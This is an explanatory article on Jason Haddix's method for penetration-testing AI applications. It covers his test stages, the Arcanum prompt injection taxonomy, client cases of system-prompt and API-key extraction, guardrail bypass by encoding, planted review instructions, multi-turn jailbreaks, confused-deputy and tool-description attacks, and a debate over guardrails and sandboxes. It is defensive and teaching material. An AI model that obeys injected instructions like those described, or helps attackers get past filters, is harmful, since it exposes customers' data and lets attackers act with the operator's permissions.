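# Jason Haddix on Security Testing of AI Applications

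## Who Jason Haddix is and what he means by testing an AI application

Jason Haddix is a penetration tester and the founder of Arcanum Information Security, an American company that tests other organisations' systems and trains people to do the same work. A penetration test (pentest) is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about attacking products built on large language models, which generate text by predicting what should come next and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI application is the whole of such a product, including its web pages, interfaces, data stores and connected tools. Haddix mainly argues that an attacker can attack any of those parts, so testing only the model will miss much of what goes wrong.

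### From bank tests to Arcanum

Haddix learned web hacking in the early 2000s from members of an underground forum. A college instructor later told him that companies paid people to do it legally. He told the story to Joe South in *Hackers Cracked AI Security*, a podcast interview from around the end of 2025. Redspin, the first consultancy he worked for, sent him to test banks. He then moved to HP, where he became director of penetration testing and worked for some of the largest American companies. Stackforce's *Jason Haddix*, a third-party copy of his professional profile, lists him at HP from 2010 to 2015.

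During his consulting years, Haddix turned up for a wireless assessment that a salesperson had sold to a client. He had brought equipment for testing office Wi-Fi, but found a point-to-point radio link between two branches of a bank. He had a week on site, so he ordered books on the technology overnight, asked around in chat rooms and pieced together a method. He told South that this is sometimes simply the job, and he later approached language models in much the same way.

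In 2015 he joined Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for its clients. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws within agreed limits. Haddix had already hunted bounties there and reached first place on the company's leaderboard, in 2014 according to his profile, though The Phillip Wylie Show's *Jason Haddix* gives the year as 2016. As an employee he ran the team that checked incoming reports, so he saw what thousands of independent hackers were finding. He noticed that they looked for flaws conventional testers skipped, especially in the code that runs in a visitor's browser. He collected their techniques in a conference talk, the Bug Hunter's Methodology, which grew too long for its slot and became a workshop, then a two-day course. His AI material has since developed in much the same way.

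From 2019 to January 2023, Haddix was head of security at the video game company Ubisoft, responsible for more than 20,000 employees. DomainTools' *Playing Defense* (2024) records two lessons he took from the job. The first is that attackers would rather buy or find a leaked password than devise a clever attack, so a company must control its secrets. The second is that nobody can defend systems they do not know they have. Both lessons apply to AI applications, where a developer may leave an access key in the model's instructions or connect a database the security team has never heard of. Haddix found he could do the executive role but did not much like it. He spent 2023 at BuddoBot, a smaller security consultancy, and started Arcanum in January 2024, encouraged by his wife Julia and his friend Daniel Miessler, a security writer.

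Arcanum began with a single course. Students then asked the company to test their systems, and by the time of the South interview the business was about half training and half consulting. AI pentests had been the largest consulting service for a year.

### A shop assistant with access to the sales database

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a chat assistant on its website. The retailer rents a language model from an AI company and writes a system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model and is not normally visible to users. In it, the retailer tells the model to answer questions about orders, stay polite and not promise discounts.

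The model has no built-in information about the retailer's returns policy, so when a customer asks about returns, the software searches a store of company documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To tell a customer where her sofa is, the assistant needs a live record, which it gets through tools. Tools are functions in other software that the model can call. One looks up orders in the sales database, and another files refund requests. A model that takes actions through tools over many steps is an agent.

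When the assistant answers, its input contains the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the database records and the customer's message, all as text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the text that has authority over it from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this by using text to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type that text into the chat or hide it in something the assistant will read later, such as a product review or a support ticket. If the text is hidden, the person using the assistant when it takes effect may be an innocent customer or one of the retailer's own staff.

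A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or rules forbid, such as instructions for making a drug. That would embarrass the retailer but wouldn't expose its customers' addresses, whereas prompt injection aimed at the order tool could.

The retailer can reduce both risks by adding guardrails, which are filters, classifiers or rules that check what goes into or comes out of the model. Haddix often uses "guardrail" more narrowly, for filters that resemble a traditional firewall, and "classifier" for a component that judges the intent of a conversation.

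### The model and the application around it

Haddix uses "AI red teaming" to mean testing a model for harmful or forbidden output. The announcement of his course at a November 2025 conference of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, contrasts "academic AI red team content" with the job of assessing systems that have AI in them (Haddix, 2025, *Attacking AI*). He told South that jailbreaking and red teaming are a subset of the subject.

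In the furniture retailer example, a red team in his sense would try to make the assistant write something abusive or dangerous and report what worked. An application tester would check whether the order tool verifies who is making a request, or whether one customer can read another's records through it. The tester would also check what else the assistant's database account can do (change prices, perhaps), whether the web page treats the model's answer as plain text or runs any code in it, and who can read the stored conversations. Several of these are ordinary web security checks on a hastily built product and have little to do with language models.

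Two of his client cases show why he insists on the wider scope. In one, a company's multi-user chat interface streamed conversation logs to the browser. Anyone who opened the browser's built-in developer tools could watch other people's conversations arrive. No one had to trick the model, and even a thorough test of its behaviour would have missed the flaw.

The other client was a security company whose product used language models to enrich information for analysts and could search the internet for news of attackers. Haddix's team planted false information in the system by using prompt injection to make the agent fetch material the team controlled. This attack went through the model, but the damage depended on what the developers had allowed the model to fetch and store. The client had not considered such an attack, which Haddix called uncomplicated.

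Some of what he reports concerns a system's architecture and involves no break-in. He described companies that had connected a model to their sales records, support tickets and internal wikis without considering that all of this data now went to an outside AI provider. In his view, whether that is acceptable depends on the company's appetite for risk and its existing contracts.

The distinction is sound, but people use the terms less consistently than his course announcement implies. Promptfoo's *Red Teaming for AI in the PNW* (2026), a testing vendor's page about its demonstrations at a Seattle-area conference, applies "AI red teaming" to prompt injection and data theft against whole applications, which Haddix calls a pentest. His own syllabus has a module on "AI Red Teaming Methodologies". In older security usage, a red team imitates a real adversary against an entire organisation. As a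 junior tester, for example, Haddix climbed through crawl spaces and carried off bins of banks' paper waiting to be shredded. Anyone commissioning a test would do better to write down which parts of the product the testers may attack than to rely on the label.

Other people had already seen the need to look beyond the model, which led to OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The same syllabus teaches that list. Haddix adds a working tester's procedure for the whole product, which he divides into seven parts, and a catalogue of prompt injection techniques.

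### The talk, the course and the labs

His public work on AI goes back at least to June 2023, when he was still at BuddoBot and appeared on the We Hack Purple Podcast to discuss how to attack language models in conversational English. He also invited listeners to the AI Village, a group that runs AI security events at the hacker conference DEF CON. AI Village's *Leadership Team* page from his BuddoBot period lists him as a board member. By November 2024 he was teaching "Red, Blue, Purple AI", a class on using AI in security work.

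Haddix has given "Attacking AI", his talk on the opposite problem, many times. He gave a free one-hour version in July 2025, which Antisyphon Training's *Anti-Cast* (2025) advertised as version 1.1, and his *Attacking AI* keynote at the Bug Bounty Village of DEF CON 33 in August. He presented the material three times within about a week in early 2026, in a webcast for the RSA Conference organisation on 25 February (Haddix's *Attacking AI*, 2026), in a keynote at BSides Seattle (Haddix's *Attacking AI* keynote, 2026), and at NDC Security in Oslo. In the Seattle version, he drew on three years of tests against live systems and described four client cases in detail. The Oslo abstract, reproduced in *Attacking AI* (2026), repeats the text of the November 2025 course announcement. These talks are best treated as one body of evidence that he keeps updating, so a case that appears in several of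 them counts only once.

The course of the same name lasts two days. Arcanum scheduled a live online run for 22 and 24 September 2026 at $2,000, with recordings for students who could not attend. According to the course page, *Attacking AI*, the class is for professionals who attack systems, defenders and technical leaders, and students need intermediate security knowledge and a basic grasp of AI. Its twelve modules begin with how companies build AI systems and where older flaws remain in them. Students then learn threat modelling, or working out who might attack a system, and how, before testing it. They go on to practise prompt injection in a lab and study jailbreaks, privacy, attacks on connected software and defences. The last module teaches Arcanum's assessment method. Haddix told South that he needs two weeks of intensive research to update the class each time he teaches it, because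 the field changes quickly.

People who don't want to pay can practise on the free labs, which are deliberately vulnerable systems that anyone may attack. Arcanum's collection started as a list of links that the company emailed to students between sessions. It opened to the public with 23 labs and had reached 71 by July 2026, according to Executive Offense's *Free AI Security Labs Update!*. Other organisations built many of the labs, but Arcanum selects them and checks that the links work. Haddix recommends starting with simple direct injection, then moving to labs with agents and tools, where he thinks the modern attack surface lies.

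In August 2026, Haddix gave "Attacking AI" again at the Black Hat conference and a newer talk, "Building Hackbots", three times at DEF CON 34. A hackbot is his word for an AI agent built to look for security flaws. That month he also published an essay disputing the idea that AI is about to end security as a profession. In the report *Team Arcanum*, Ryan Bonner, the company's lead security engineer, summarizes the essay as arguing that AI multiplies expertise without replacing it, though the loss of entry-level jobs is a real problem. Miessler praised the essay but thought 2026 might have been the last normal year for Black Hat and DEF CON.

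### Executive Offense and his commercial interests

Haddix's newsletter, Executive Offense, has the motto "where offensive security meets security strategy", and its readership is mixed. Some issues discuss the worries of security chiefs, while others walk beginners through an exercise. The newsletter used to cover AI only occasionally. In an early run of eleven issues, three titles mention AI or ChatGPT, while others cover ransomware, passwords and mobile apps. Executive Offense's *Archive* and its author page, *Jason Haddix*, together list fourteen issues from 29 January to 31 July 2026, and twelve of them have AI or agents in the title or subtitle.

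The Executive Offense newsletter also carries advertising. *Arcanum At Camp*, the issue before the August conferences, included a paid slot for the data security company Varonis, promoting a demonstration of AI agents leaking customer records, essentially the same risk the newsletter covers.

Sources disagree on when Haddix's job ended at Flare, a company that monitors the open and criminal internet for threats to its clients. Flare (2024) announced him as field chief information security officer, an advisory role in which he would help guide the company's strategy and represent it among security professionals. The copied profile lists the job as ending in November 2025, but the RSA webcast page still gave him the title in February 2026. Whatever his formal position, he was still working with Flare in July, when his newsletter invited readers to a panel on the limits of guardrails, with Haddix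 and Rob Bair of Anthropic as speakers and Flare's chief executive, Norman Menz, as moderator.

Haddix therefore earns money when companies decide that their AI products need testing and when people decide to learn how to test them. This gives him a reason to stress how weak such products are and to believe that human testers will stay in demand. These incentives do not make him wrong. A larger problem is that his best evidence comes from unnamed clients. He chooses which cases to tell, and outsiders cannot check the details or how typical the cases are. They are adequate evidence that a given kind of failure happens, but not of how often it happens across the industry, and he has published no count of his tests and their results that would show this.

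## How he tests an AI application and classifies what he finds

Haddix divides a test into seven parts: the inputs, the ecosystem around the product, the model, the prompt engineering, the data, the application itself, and the pivot into other systems. This list comes from an interview with the YouTube channel NetworkChuck and does not appear in his announcement of his November 2025 course or in his 2026 syllabus. An automated summary of the interview, Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)*, gives the number of parts as six but lists all seven. Coconote's *AI Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), which covers the same interview, lists six and leaves out the application. The outline of his Oslo talk on daily.dev omits both the application and the model. The order barely changes between versions, so a client offered a six-part test is probably being offered the same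 method, but should check that it includes ordinary web testing.

These outlines do not assign repairs. In practice, that mostly depends on who controls each part.

### From the inputs to the pivot

The tester first finds every route outside text can take to reach the model. The furniture retailer's assistant has a chat box, but it may also read product reviews, support tickets, uploaded photographs and whatever its tools return. Some AI applications have no chat box, and Coconote lists internal staff tools and back-end analysis systems among the places where flaws occur. This step mainly produces a map of these routes, though a route nobody knew about can be a finding in itself. If the retailer's managers believe the assistant reads only company documents, but it also reads reviews that anyone can post, the product's owner has to decide whether it should read them.

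The word "ecosystem" has two senses in Haddix's material. The AI Security Podcast (2025) describes an attack that uses the model to reach a company's developers and connected applications. For example, an attacker might type something into the retailer's chat that has no effect on the assistant but runs as code when an employee opens the stored conversation in a log viewer. For his RSA webcast, Haddix used the word more broadly, to include plugins, automations, the systems developers use to build and release software, and components from outside suppliers. The team that runs the log viewer is responsible for flaws in it, but a flaw in a framework such as LangChain, which developers use to connect models to tools, may need a fix from the framework's maintainers. Haddix often tests these frameworks, according to Video Highlight.

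Haddix uses "red teaming" in a narrow sense, to mean attacking the model. He belongs to BT6, a group led by the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter, which tries to jailbreak a model within 24 hours. Haddix told South that Pliny and a few others do most of the work, and that some tricks from the earliest models still work on recent ones. Clients have difficulty fixing the flaws this testing finds. Devansh points out in *AI pentest scoping playbook* that a company renting its model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot audit the weights or test the training. The retailer could report the problem to its supplier, change models or limit what the assistant discusses. Before paying for a week of jailbreaking, it should ask whether anyone on its staff could act on the results.

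Testing the prompt engineering means trying to recover the developer's instructions and then judging what they contain. Haddix once got OpenAI's GPT-4o to disclose its system prompt through a roundabout creative task. According to Video Highlight, he found an instruction to mirror the user's emotions shortly before people began complaining in public that the model was too agreeable. The instruction explained some odd behaviour but exposed no customer data. A leaked system prompt is therefore often a minor finding, unless it contains something an attacker could use. Developers can remove a secret from the prompt, but they must also replace the secret because someone may already have a copy.

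The data part concerns what the model can retrieve and who can change it. If a customer of the furniture retailer can get the assistant to quote a supplier's contract, the search behind the assistant did not check whether the customer was allowed to see it. The owner of the documents decides who may read them, and the team that built the search has to enforce that decision. The tester also plants false material for the assistant to find later.

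The application part covers logins, access to other customers' records and how the web page displays the model's answers. The chat interface that streamed everyone's conversations to the browser had a flaw in this part, which its developers could fix without changing the model.

Finally, the tester pivots, using one success to reach other systems. Suppose the retailer's order tool logs in with an account that can also open the payroll system. Whoever manages accounts and permissions must fix that, even though the attack started in a chat window. An interviewee in SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) describes the same routine of taking over an identity, seeing what it can reach, stealing a token (a digital pass used in place of a password) and moving on to the next system.

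When the target is an agent, Haddix instead starts by mapping its tools, because they are what an attacker can use. He then finds out what the developer has told the agent not to do and looks for bugs in those rules. He takes this approach in Executive Offense's *Labs2Learn*, his series of exercises for beginners.

### What went wrong at his clients

At NDC Security, Haddix described extracting system prompts and API keys from corporate AI systems in healthcare and the car industry, according to daily.dev. An API key is a password one program uses to access another. The developers had treated the system prompt as a private settings file, but the model reads it as text and can repeat it to a user. The possible damage depends on what the keys opened, since a key to patient records would matter far more than one to a mapping service.

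Another client had put a sales bot in Slack, the workplace chat program, where it collected customer data from several sources. According to Video Highlight, the bot's permissions were too broad and nothing checked the requests it sent to other software. Coconote adds that an attacker could use prompt injection to write notes in business records and set off further attacks. A bot that answers salespeople's questions needs to read customer records, but it seldom needs the write access this one had.

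The Oslo talk also covered an attack on the AI feature of a vendor's SIEM, which is software that gathers an organisation's security logs so that analysts can search them. The vendor may be the security company whose agent Haddix's team fed false information, since both products used AI to help security analysts.

Haddix names none of these clients, but in the Oslo talk he identifies one target, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, whose guardrails he got past by encoding text. Other testers report similar errors. In *AI Security*, the testing firm SRLabs describes the easiest way into the systems it has examined as "ordinary": a debugging page left switched on, an account with too many privileges, or an identity token the assistant should not have held. Like Haddix, SRLabs sells tests, and it gives no counts, but its independent description makes his stories more believable. SRLabs checks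 configuration and identity before testing the model, which seems a sensible order when time is short.

This agreement leaves Haddix open to the complaint that he has found nothing new. A review published with his DEF CON keynote calls the talk useful but "solid craft, not groundbreaking research", with individual findings that others had already documented. The same site's review of his Seattle keynote praises "original work from the field". The site labels both "AI review", so a model may have written them, and the two verdicts are hard to reconcile. The complaint is still fair. SpecterOps' interviewee says much the same about the whole field, that prompt injection is new but the databases, tokens and attack paths around it are not. A client with a key in its system prompt needs someone to find it, even if the discovery is unoriginal. But a company that already employs good web testers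 may have more of the necessary skill than it thinks.

### When the same test gives different results

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, which makes it hard to test like ordinary software. Hussein Bahmad, a penetration testing manager, writes in NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* that traditional testing assumes the tester can define the right output for a given input. For example, a discount calculator should always return 10 for an order of 100. But a model asked to summarise meeting notes might produce three bullet points or two paragraphs, and both could be correct.

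Bahmad describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team tested known jailbreak patterns and was satisfied with its coverage. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation the team had not tested. Adding more prompts to the test suite would not have solved this, he argues, because nobody can list everything an attacker might type. He wants testers to define limits on the system's behaviour and check that it stays within them. The second article in the series, also from NVISO, places those limits at three checkpoints: input, processing and output.

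He concedes that traditional methods still suit the software around the model, such as logins, output filters and limits on how often someone can send requests. Haddix's method spends a good deal of its effort on that software. For example, a tester who calls the retailer's order tool directly can get a yes-or-no answer on whether it will open another customer's record. The objection is much stronger against the model and prompt-engineering parts, and against any attack that must go through the model to reach the data, because twenty failed attempts there prove little, even though one success proves that a flaw exists.

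Haddix tests mostly by hand, so he can vary an attack in ways that a fixed list of patterns does not allow. Manual testing doesn't make the results repeatable, so a client should ask how many times he tried the attack behind each model finding, how many times it worked, and which model version and settings he used. Otherwise the client's developers may try the attack once after a repair, see it fail and wrongly conclude that they have fixed the flaw.

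### Four questions about a prompt injection

Prompt injection appears in several of the seven parts, so Haddix keeps a separate catalogue of it, the Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy. Its design borrows from Metasploit, a toolkit in which testers combine interchangeable attack modules. He describes four headings in Executive Offense's *(Release) The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5*: intents, techniques, evasions and inputs.

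An intent is what the attacker wants. Haddix gave South several examples, including jailbreaking the model, listing the tools it can call, making an agent send a web request and attacking other users. A technique is the way the attacker manipulates the model. One early technique wrapped a forbidden request in a story. Developers have since trained models to resist the best-known version, though variants of it still work. Another technique imitates the markers that mark the start and end of the system prompt, so that the model treats the attacker's words as the developer's.

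An evasion gets the text past a guardrail or classifier, perhaps by encoding it or putting it into an invented language. Evasions are easy to confuse with techniques, which work on the model itself rather than the filter in front of it. An input is where the text enters, such as a chat box or a retrieved document.

The fourth category, inputs, was added later. An early copy of the project's page, *Prompt Injection Taxonomy*, lists only intents, techniques and evasions. Summaries of the NetworkChuck interview and the Oslo talk give the fourth category as "utilities". Inputs are more useful in a client's report because they show the developers where the hostile text got in.

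Suppose a tester, with the furniture retailer's permission, posts a lamp review containing an instruction, in Dutch, for any AI reading it to recommend the lamp in every answer. The retailer's filter checks only English. The tester then uses another account to ask the assistant about sofas, and the assistant recommends the lamp. A report could classify this invented finding as follows.

| Heading | Question | Entry in the report |
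|---|---|---|
| Intent | What did the attacker want? | To steer the assistant's recommendations |
| Technique | How did the text manipulate the model? | Indirect injection, through an instruction hidden in material the assistant retrieved |
| Evasion | How did it avoid the filter? | Translation into a language the filter did not check |
| Input | Where did it enter? | A public product review, fetched through RAG |

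The tester still has to add how serious the flaw is, how often the attack worked and who should act. In this case, the team that feeds reviews to the assistant could stop doing so, or at least stop the assistant from treating reviews as instructions. The four entries cannot determine the severity, because they would also describe a review that sent customers to a fraudulent shop.

### More turns, more tools

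Version 1.6.1, which Haddix (2026) announced on 8 July, expanded the catalogue from 107 entries to 172. The additions include 41 techniques, 12 evasions and 9 intents, according to Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*. The new intents include running up the victim's bill for model use and leaking data between customers who share a service.

In the same announcement, Haddix writes that the familiar single message telling a model to ignore its instructions is "no longer where the action is". Many of the new techniques take several turns. An attacker may start with a harmless question and ask for slightly more each time, or get the model to cite its own earlier answers as justification. An attacker may also forge earlier parts of the conversation so that the model appears to have already agreed. A filter that examines each message separately can miss these attacks.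 Testing for them is also slower, since the tester must hold whole conversations and keep the transcripts.

Other additions concern agents. An attacker can hide instructions in the descriptions an agent reads to learn what its tools do. A tool may also be harmless when a company approves it and become malicious later. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone who lacks permission for an action gets the agent to perform it with the agent's own permissions. The furniture retailer's refund tool would be an obvious target. A third group of techniques interferes with the intermediate reasoning that some models produce before they answer, for instance by supplying false reasoning that leads to the attacker's conclusion.

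Like Haddix, others have turned to agents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks, defences and evaluation methods specific to them. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announces that the company's taxonomy has a new category for agents that widen their permissions or replace their goals, among other failures. An agent can do either without an attacker, so the category includes failures that a catalogue of prompt injection would not cover.

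Each Arcanum entry now has a permanent reference code. A tester can write "PIT-T-29" in a report, and the client can look it up and find what Haddix lists as Crescendo, a conversation that escalates gradually. Most entries also give other organisations' names for the same thing, drawn from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from NIST, the American standards agency. A client that already tracks its risks under one of those schemes can file the finding under an existing category. A separate tag marks attacks that require access to the model's weights or internals, and testers can usually leave those attacks out when the client rents its model.

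The codes will help only if other people use them. They might, since OWASP's *Prompt Injection Testing*, a procedure for checking AI applications, is based on the Arcanum taxonomy.

### HiddenLayer's catalogue, and what no catalogue counts

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published a rival scheme a year before Haddix's July release, in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025). The scheme groups similar prompts, meaning the text sent to a model, into techniques, and similar techniques into tactics. It classifies objectives separately because an attacker's purpose is rarely visible in the text. The company intended the scheme to fit under the prompt injection categories of OWASP and MITRE ATLAS.

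Haddix puts intent first, which suits a tester because a tester chooses a goal before attacking. A defender reading logs has only the prompts and the system's response, and must guess the goal from them. Parker and colleagues therefore advise analysts to record the technique first and infer the objective when the context supports it. Haddix's tester could record the intent of the lamp review with certainty, but the retailer's security team, finding the review months later, might wonder whether it was an attack, a joke or clumsy advertising.

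In *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, Lu (2026) rebuilt the list of objectives after deciding that it mixed different kinds of things. For example, it included filter evasion, although attackers normally evade a filter to achieve something else. Haddix avoids this mistake by listing evasions separately. But he does list jailbreaking as an intent, and Lu argues that it too may only be a step towards stealing data or misusing a tool. A tester who records only "jailbreak" has not told the client what an attacker would gain.

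HiddenLayer's new objectives fall under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security teams traditionally protect. The lamp review would count as recommendation steering, which falls under integrity. This grouping makes the business consequence clearer than Haddix's flat list of intents does. His scheme better shows where the text came in, which HiddenLayer has no separate layer for.

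Lu also removed several techniques or merged them into others, arguing that a catalogue of every possible prompt pattern becomes too noisy to help defenders. Haddix's July announcement is almost entirely about additions. His list is still manageable at 172 entries, and CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* has more than 220 named techniques. These totals are a poor measure of quality because they mostly reflect how finely each author divides the subject.

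These totals don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed. In the NetworkChuck interview, Haddix mentioned 9.9 trillion possible attack combinations, according to Video Highlight. That figure comes from multiplying a catalogue's headings together, and an unknown share of the combinations would fail. He also acknowledged that many jailbreaks work inconsistently because developers patch them. The taxonomy includes no success rate for each entry and no estimate of how often real attackers use it.

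Figures from bug bounties fill only part of this gap. NVISO cites a finding by the bounty company HackerOne that valid prompt injection reports rose by 540% in 2025. That could reflect more flaws, more AI products, or more hackers looking for flaws. To learn which attacks matter for its own product, a company would have to record every attempt in its tests, including failures, under consistent names. Parker and colleagues propose using their techniques this way to find which methods a given model is worst at resisting, and Haddix's codes would work equally well.

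## What he says protects an AI application

Haddix told South that he sometimes has no great answer when clients ask how to defend a product he has just broken. He recommends defence in depth, which means stacking imperfect protections so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. He listed seven: pattern checks on the web application, encoding of its output, a guardrail on what enters the model, a classifier on what leaves it, a model tuned for safety, security instructions in the system prompt, and access controls, based on who the user is, for databases and agents. He said that using all seven still "only gets you to 98 percentile".

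He offered no measurement for that figure, which is probably best read as "most attacks". Taken literally, it is weaker than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts, which anyone could type into a chat box in an afternoon.

### Three layers around the shop assistant

In the NetworkChuck interview, Haddix grouped his protections into a web layer, an AI layer and a layer for data and tools, according to Coconote.

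The furniture retailer's web layer includes the page that displays the assistant's answers. Input validation rejects data in the wrong form, such as an order number with letters in it. Output encoding turns characters that a browser might run as code into harmless text. If the retailer's log viewer also encodes its output, a script typed into the chat will appear on an employee's screen as text. Neither measure would stop the lamp review, because it is a well-formed paragraph. Both add very little delay, but developers must remember to apply them wherever the model's text appears.

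According to the notes to another podcast interview, Simply Defensive's *From Blue Team Challenges to AI Innovations*, Haddix explained that input validation is "a losing game for LLM security", though the wording may not be his. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with what he told South, which was to use pattern checks in the web application and put guardrails and classifiers around the model. Validation needs a definition of valid input, which exists for an order number but not for a customer's question, and a malicious instruction can be an ordinary sentence.

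Developers can also validate the requests a model sends to its tools, which nobody did for the Slack sales bot. The retailer's refund tool can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the refund does not exceed the price paid, using ordinary code that nothing typed into the chat can change.

At the AI layer, a guardrail might block a message asking for the system prompt, and a classifier might block an abusive answer. These filters stop familiar and careless attacks but often miss the evasions in Haddix's taxonomy. Haddix told South that the filters were "all pretty weak right now". Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a trade-off between their speed and strength. A small, fast filter cannot decode some hidden instructions that the larger model behind it can decode and follow. A filter as capable as the main model slows every message and costs more to run.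 The delay and upkeep multiply in products with several agents.

Haddix recommends least privilege for data and tools, which means giving each key and account only the access its job requires. The assistant's order tool should only be able to read the logged-in customer's orders. An attacker who takes control of the assistant then gets little that he couldn't already see. The retailer could also switch off tools that a task does not need. Computer Science 161 (2026), a university security course, distinguishes fixed rules of this kind from a dynamic policy, which determines the necessary tools from each user's request.

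Least privilege cannot prevent harm that falls within the assistant's proper permissions. The lamp review works without extra access, since the retailer wants the assistant to read reviews and recommend furniture. The main drawback of least privilege is the labour, because someone has to work out what access each tool needs and check again whenever the product gains a feature.

### Why he expects no patch for prompt injection

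Haddix told South that he does not blame the models, which are built to answer questions. He doubts that anyone can ever guarantee a safe exchange between a user and a model "with this architecture". In February 2026 he made the same argument in Executive Offense's *The Autonomous Offense Era*, citing OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

David C of the NCSC explains the problem more fully in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), comparing it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent that attack by fixing the command in advance and passing the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and other text. Developers can label outside material as data or train the model to give their instructions priority,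 but both measures only make an attack harder.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, so he wants developers to limit what a deceived model can do. He likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under it, the shop assistant would lose the refund tool while it reads a stranger's review. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

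Haddix quotes OpenAI less carefully. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) does say that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But Haddix also quotes OpenAI as saying "fundamental security challenges", a phrase that does not appear in the post. He suggests quoting OpenAI in the executive summaries of test reports, so testers should use the genuine sentence.

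He also leaves out OpenAI's optimism about reducing the risk. The company trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections that worked against its browser agent, then retrained the agent to resist them. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also persist without making the web unusable.

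Later events support the view that no single patch will work. In July 2026 the developer Simon Willison, who has catalogued these attacks for years, described hidden instructions that Microsoft's Copilot could copy from one Word document into the next. Microsoft had had 144 days to respond, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack. Jailbreaks are similarly persistent. In Executive Offense's *FireSideChats*, Haddix and Bonner discussed the impossibility of preventing them all, after Amazon researchers found one in Anthropic's Fable model within four days of its public release.

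### Whether guardrails are worth having

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that guardrails do not work and make their buyers overconfident. Vendors usually test guardrails against a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested guardrails and other defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and found every defence easy to break. He is even more critical of security instructions in the system prompt, one of Haddix's seven items. He says such instructions failed completely in HackAPrompt.

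Schulhoff prefers narrow permissions, isolation of any code the model runs, and good monitoring. Much of this falls under Haddix's third layer, so they mainly disagree about whether the second layer is worth paying for. David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group takes a position between them. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025), he accepts guardrails as an extra defence but warns that attackers can bypass every one, so developers should not make them the main control. Haddix's full list is consistent with that.

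Schulhoff's alternative also has a gap, because the lamp review would still work on a chatbot with proper data permissions. He says that a chatbot connected to a document store needs no special resistance to injection if the company has set those permissions properly. The retailer would have to keep reviews out of the assistant's input or accept imperfect filtering.

Willison puts more trust in restricted network access and in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files and systems a program can reach. If the shop assistant can contact only the order system, an attacker who hijacks it cannot make it send customer records to an outside server. But in July 2026 Ayush Paul got Claude's chat product to leak a user's name, home city and employer, despite a rule limiting which web addresses it could open. Anthropic closed that route by tightening the rule, whereas developers can rarely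 be as sure that they have fixed a model's behaviour.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the claim "guardrails don't work" has become too strong, at least for the best products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action without asking a person. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test three models running in this mode, and none of the firm's 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded.

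That is a strong result, but some attacks could still succeed. If the 720 attempts were independent samples of what real attackers do, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not really independent, though, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Neither calculation covers attackers who study the defence and invent a new attack.

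In August, soon after Willison wrote about those figures, the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that led the agent to run malicious code from a downloaded archive. He said it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the clean-up. The attack was not strictly prompt injection, because the model followed no hidden instruction. A sandbox would still have limited the damage, which is why both Rehberger and Willison recommend one.

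Willison (2026) reports on an informal contest in which 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. The assistant's system prompt contained rules against obeying emails, so the result is weak evidence against Schulhoff's dismissal of such rules, though the model's training may be the main reason the attempts failed. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

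Asking a person to approve each action protects less than it appears to. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. If the furniture retailer's staff must approve every refund, many will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Requiring approval only for large or unusual refunds would make more sense.

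These results come mostly from coding agents and recent Anthropic models. A retailer using a cheaper model and another company's filter cannot assume the same protection, so it should ask its tester to attack that filter.

### The records an investigator needs

If the retailer discovers that its assistant has been recommending the same lamp for a month, an investigator would need records of what the assistant read and answered to find out why. In AI Security Podcast's *The Future of AI Security is Scaffolding, Agents & The Browser* (2025), Haddix and Miessler said that privacy regulations in some regions can stop a company from keeping those records, so it may be unable to detect or investigate a malicious prompt.

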